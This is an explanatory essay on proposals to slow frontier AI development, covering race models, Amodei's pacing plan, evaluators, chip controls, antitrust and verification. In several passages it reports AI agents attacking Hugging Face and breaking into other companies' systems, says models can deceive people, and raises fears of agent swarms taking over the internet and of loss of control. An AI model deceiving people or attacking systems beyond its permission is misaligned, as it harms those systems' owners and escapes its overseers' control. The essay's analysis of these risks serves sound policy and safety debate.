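The model is simplified. Real rivals can slow by degrees, they start from unequal positions, and there are more than two of them. The model also assumes that winning the race is safe. Suppose instead that both sides believe any race, even by one side alone, has a 25 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control, which counts as −20 for everyone. Racing alone for a prize of 10 is then worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from a joint slowdown. But if B races anyway, A still does slightly better by racing (−3.5) than by standing aside (−4.25). Each side would now slow if it trusted the other to do so. Evidence of danger would therefore make inspections and reassurance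 much more useful, though it would not end the race by itself.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. The model varies the gap between the rivals, the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

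### Companies and countries

A slowdown is easier to enforce among American developers, because one government can penalise them all. Pressure on a single company tends to benefit its rivals, as when OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours regulation partly because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

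No outsider can penalise the United States and China equally. Most forms of pressure hurt American developers more, so a coalition that used them all could slow American developers and let Chinese developers take the lead.

The United States could slow down alone for a while by using up its lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and cut their speed by a third while Chinese developers keep their current pace. The Chinese catch up after 18 months, when the Americans have made six months less progress than they would have at full speed. If the Americans stopped altogether, the Chinese would catch up after six months. Either way, the Americans can delay their own progress by only six months before they lose their lead.

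The size of the lead is therefore crucial. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It argued that safety rules would have too little effect to decide the race. Other estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow somewhat if the Americans did, which would make the lead last longer.

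### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
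2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Developers could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer went further. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists other things developers could limit: the computing power used in training, the way they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

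Amodei's proposed international steps start with a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, then move to shared testing and a standards body, and possibly end with a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Kumari reports that Amodei says any agreement must be either strongly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would give no decisive military advantage.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within two days. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed pacing in her annual speech on 16 September, according to The Brussels Times. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

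Musk qualified his endorsement because he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect people from its misuse, but the developer could still use it to build the next one, and outsiders would know less about the withheld model's capabilities.

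### What had changed by December

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six evaluators from METR work inside Anthropic; OpenAI has promised similar access |
| Industry coordination | No joint limit on the pace of development |
| Global coordination | A US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel, but no limit on pace |

Anthropic gave the METR team laptops, offices and internal tools in October. The team may publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. METR has more freedom than evaluators that are trusted less, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, which needs permission to publish.

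In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that developers have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, because the developers also want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative questions METR's independence. It says one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, a billion dollars over five years. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

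Despite Amodei's appeal, Anthropic has sped up. In a separate study published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its models had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next model would slip by six weeks to January, and more than 100 employees would move to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but a company that doubled its pace and lost six weeks a year would still move about 1.8 times as fast as before. The delay does at least show that a developer can hold back a model while its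 rivals carry on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, along with broader pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would accept a pause that bound every country and company, since fear of being overtaken would then be no reason to refuse.

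### Chip controls and Beijing's reply

Amodei wants talks with China, but he also wants tighter limits on its access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against smuggling, remote access and model theft. He believes these restrictions could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Combining these demands is reasonable, because a larger lead would let American developers slow down for longer without falling behind.

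Beijing saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times said the plan sought to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. Anthropic's record makes this suspicion easier to understand. In December 2025, nine months before the proposal, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap.

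China also has its own reasons to refuse a slowdown. The Brussels Times points out that China is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI models and adding electricity generation much faster, so a slowdown now would hold it back just as its advantages were growing.

The bigger problem is that China would face the chip controls whether or not it slowed down, so the controls give it no reason to slow down. Washington could instead let Chinese developers rent more computing power if they accepted inspections. Renting would be safer than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who cheats.

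It is also uncertain how hard China is trying to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that Washington should avoid provoking it. They think a race could end with the rival ahead, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. If they are right about China, American talk of winning at all costs could prompt it to start racing.

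### "We slow if you do"

With a conditional commitment, a government or company can offer to slow down without risking being the only one to do so. It might promise to train no model above a certain size next year if named rivals make the same promise by March and admit inspectors. It would also have to specify what would release it from the promise, or the first ambiguous report of cheating could end the arrangement.

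Nuclear testing provides a precedent. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped that November, without a treaty or inspectors, and none of them tested again for almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed after months of secret preparation and exploded dozens of bombs by early November. The other two could detect a large explosion, but they missed the preparations, so the Soviets got a head start. A developer that secretly prepared data and code during an AI slowdown could get a similar head start.

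A promise to match rivals can also lower standards. OpenAI, for example, has the option of relaxing its safeguards to match a reckless rival. Such a promise improves safety only if some developer becomes more cautious first.

An offer to slow down will be more believable if the side making it gives something up, or would lose something by breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means arranging to lose something if you break a promise. For a slowdown, a company could deposit a billion dollars that it would lose if inspectors caught it cheating. A government could also give something up at the start, by dismantling a cluster of chips, or throughout, by leaving chips idle for as long as the slowdown lasts.

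Patell and Guest explain why such signals may fail. If a decisive lead in AI is worth a trillion dollars, an aggressive government would willingly lose a billion-dollar deposit to get it. Intentions can also change, so Beijing might believe an American president who promised restraint and still worry about the next one. But a modest signal may be enough if a rival doubts that AI can bring a decisive advantage. Promises that last months and come up for renewal also help, since neither side has to trust the other for long.

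### The law against agreeing to slow down

Competing companies that agreed to slow down together could break the law. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering their benefits. For other agreements, judges apply a "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

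Holland & Knight warn that a court could class a pacing agreement as an output restriction, and that a safety argument would then probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Customers could also sue the developers for three times their losses.

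The agreement's legal risk depends heavily on its wording and substance. A court would treat companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetables more leniently than companies that promise one another to delay releases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government.

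Amodei acknowledges the problem and suggests government mediation or waivers of competition law. An American waiver would not bind other countries, and the EU also bans agreements that limit production. The European Commission could therefore help with little effort by publishing the conditions under which it would not prosecute a safety agreement. It should insist that any limit be public and that independent inspectors check it, because a secret agreement to delay products would look the same whether its purpose was safety or profit.

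### What inspectors could check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what governments would need to monitor to restrain AI. Barnett works at MIRI, which produced the draft treaty discussed in the previous section.

| What the parties limit | How they could check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Production of new AI chips | Counts at the few plants that make them | Little, while there are so few plants |
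| Chips already sold | Ownership registers and site visits | Smuggled chips, military sites |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use | What the chips are computing |
| Large training runs | Monitors on chips, workload records | Runs spread over many small sites; tampering |
| Research on better algorithms | Interviews, inspectors inside companies | Ideas, secret government programmes |
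| Deletion of a dangerous model | No reliable method | Copies, each small enough for one hard drive |

Most AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, which makes counting it feasible. If monitors on the chips proved unreliable, the parties could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm that they were off, but this would also stop any useful work they were doing.

Large training runs are much harder to hide than small ones. A secret site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, working at half their maximum speed, could perform 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in about 23 days. If a rival had two and a half months to detect cheating, the run would finish well before that deadline. The site would use perhaps 14 megawatts, no more than many factories. It would need more than six years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. A treaty that limits only the largest runs is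 therefore fairly easy to police, but it will stop working once smaller runs can produce dangerous models.

Speed limits on self-improvement would be the hardest to verify, because a data centre where an AI is designing its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The New Indian Express points out that self-improvement is in this way more like underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 treaty left out, than like the missiles that satellites could count in the 1970s.

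Inspectors inside a company could tell the difference, but companies may not let them report it. Anthropic removed many details of what was driving its faster progress from METR's November study. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern, and Anthropic would presumably let Chinese inspectors see far less than METR, an American nonprofit it had invited in. Inspectors could instead report only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit, provided both governments trusted them to judge that.

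Outside actors have the most leverage over chip production. Taiwan and South Korea could record every AI processor and every stack of high-bandwidth memory that leaves their plants, and the Netherlands could record where ASML's machines go. They could do this without threatening the United States, and negotiators would already have the registers if Washington and Beijing ever wanted a slowdown. The registers would miss Chinese production unless Beijing agreed to a similar count.

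### The closing window

Barnett argues that governments should prepare now even if they do not yet want to restrain AI, because some developments would be very hard to undo. Chips would be difficult to find once they have spread to thousands of owners. A published algorithm or a released model is almost impossible to take back.

Improving algorithms may be the most urgent problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> calculations to train today. At the slower rate, it would take only 10<sup>24</sup> after a little over six years, so much smaller clusters could train it. At the faster rate, this would happen in about 20 months. The rate could fall during a slowdown, as it might after a chip cut-off.

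Training is also much easier to restrain than use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a frontier model, but it can run a copy on a few. If such a model could automate AI research, a government would have to monitor even small clusters to keep the model from building something worse. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, and warns that they may pass the point of no return without recognising it.

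Some of the obstacles he lists are reversible. Governments can change their minds about admitting inspectors, and AI companies can lose political influence. A frightening accident might make a slowdown easier to agree on, but governments would still need to know where the chips were, and they could not build a register of them in a week. The closing-window argument is therefore a very strong case for tracking chips and testing inspection methods now, but a weaker one for slowing down immediately, because a slowdown that ignored chip sales and published research would not stop the window from closing.

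### The case against a slowdown

A slowdown would delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this loss seriously. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. But if the extra year lowered the risk of human extinction by just 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives on average. Whether a delay would save lives overall depends almost entirely on whether people use the time to make AI safer, and the extra time might not reduce the risk at all.

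Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have such behaviour to study. This is a good argument for continuing to experiment with existing models during a slowdown, and for keeping enough computing power available to do so.

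Critics also point to past warnings that did not come true. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, initially withheld the full version of its model GPT-2, fearing it would be used to produce fake news and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) notes that no catastrophe followed its release. Governments should ask for evidence before they restrict an industry, but an exaggerated warning about a weak text generator is a poor guide to the risks of agents that have already broken into other companies' systems.

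A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic can afford audits that would ruin a start-up, and a limit on training would stop challengers from catching up, which is why The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel. Regulators could exempt small training runs, but a company trying to overtake Anthropic could not use that exemption. Regulators could reduce this harm to competition by giving smaller developers public money for testing and by setting an expiry date for the limits.

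Less careful developers would benefit most if they stayed outside the agreement, as in the version of the game where only one side faces a penalty. A purely voluntary slowdown has this weakness because the developers who sign up are likely to be the ones who worry most about safety. Even so, careful companies can sometimes slow down first without losing much. Anthropic may lose some sales by delaying a model for six weeks, but it is unlikely to lose its place at the frontier.

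Finally, a slowdown could end in a sudden leap. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips, so that each year their computing capacity grows 3.3-fold and their algorithms become three times as efficient. When the limit ends, they will have nearly 100 times as much effective compute as when it began. They could jump two model generations at once, with no chance to learn from the one in between. Even if their algorithms did not improve during the slowdown, their effective compute would grow 11-fold.

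An agreement could prevent most of this by limiting chip purchases as well as training, or by raising the training limit in steps and requiring tests after each one. Limiting chip purchases would hurt Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix, so the countries that make AI hardware would have to bear part of the slowdown's cost. Raising the limit in steps would be cheaper, but developers with large stocks of idle chips would repeatedly press their governments to skip a step.
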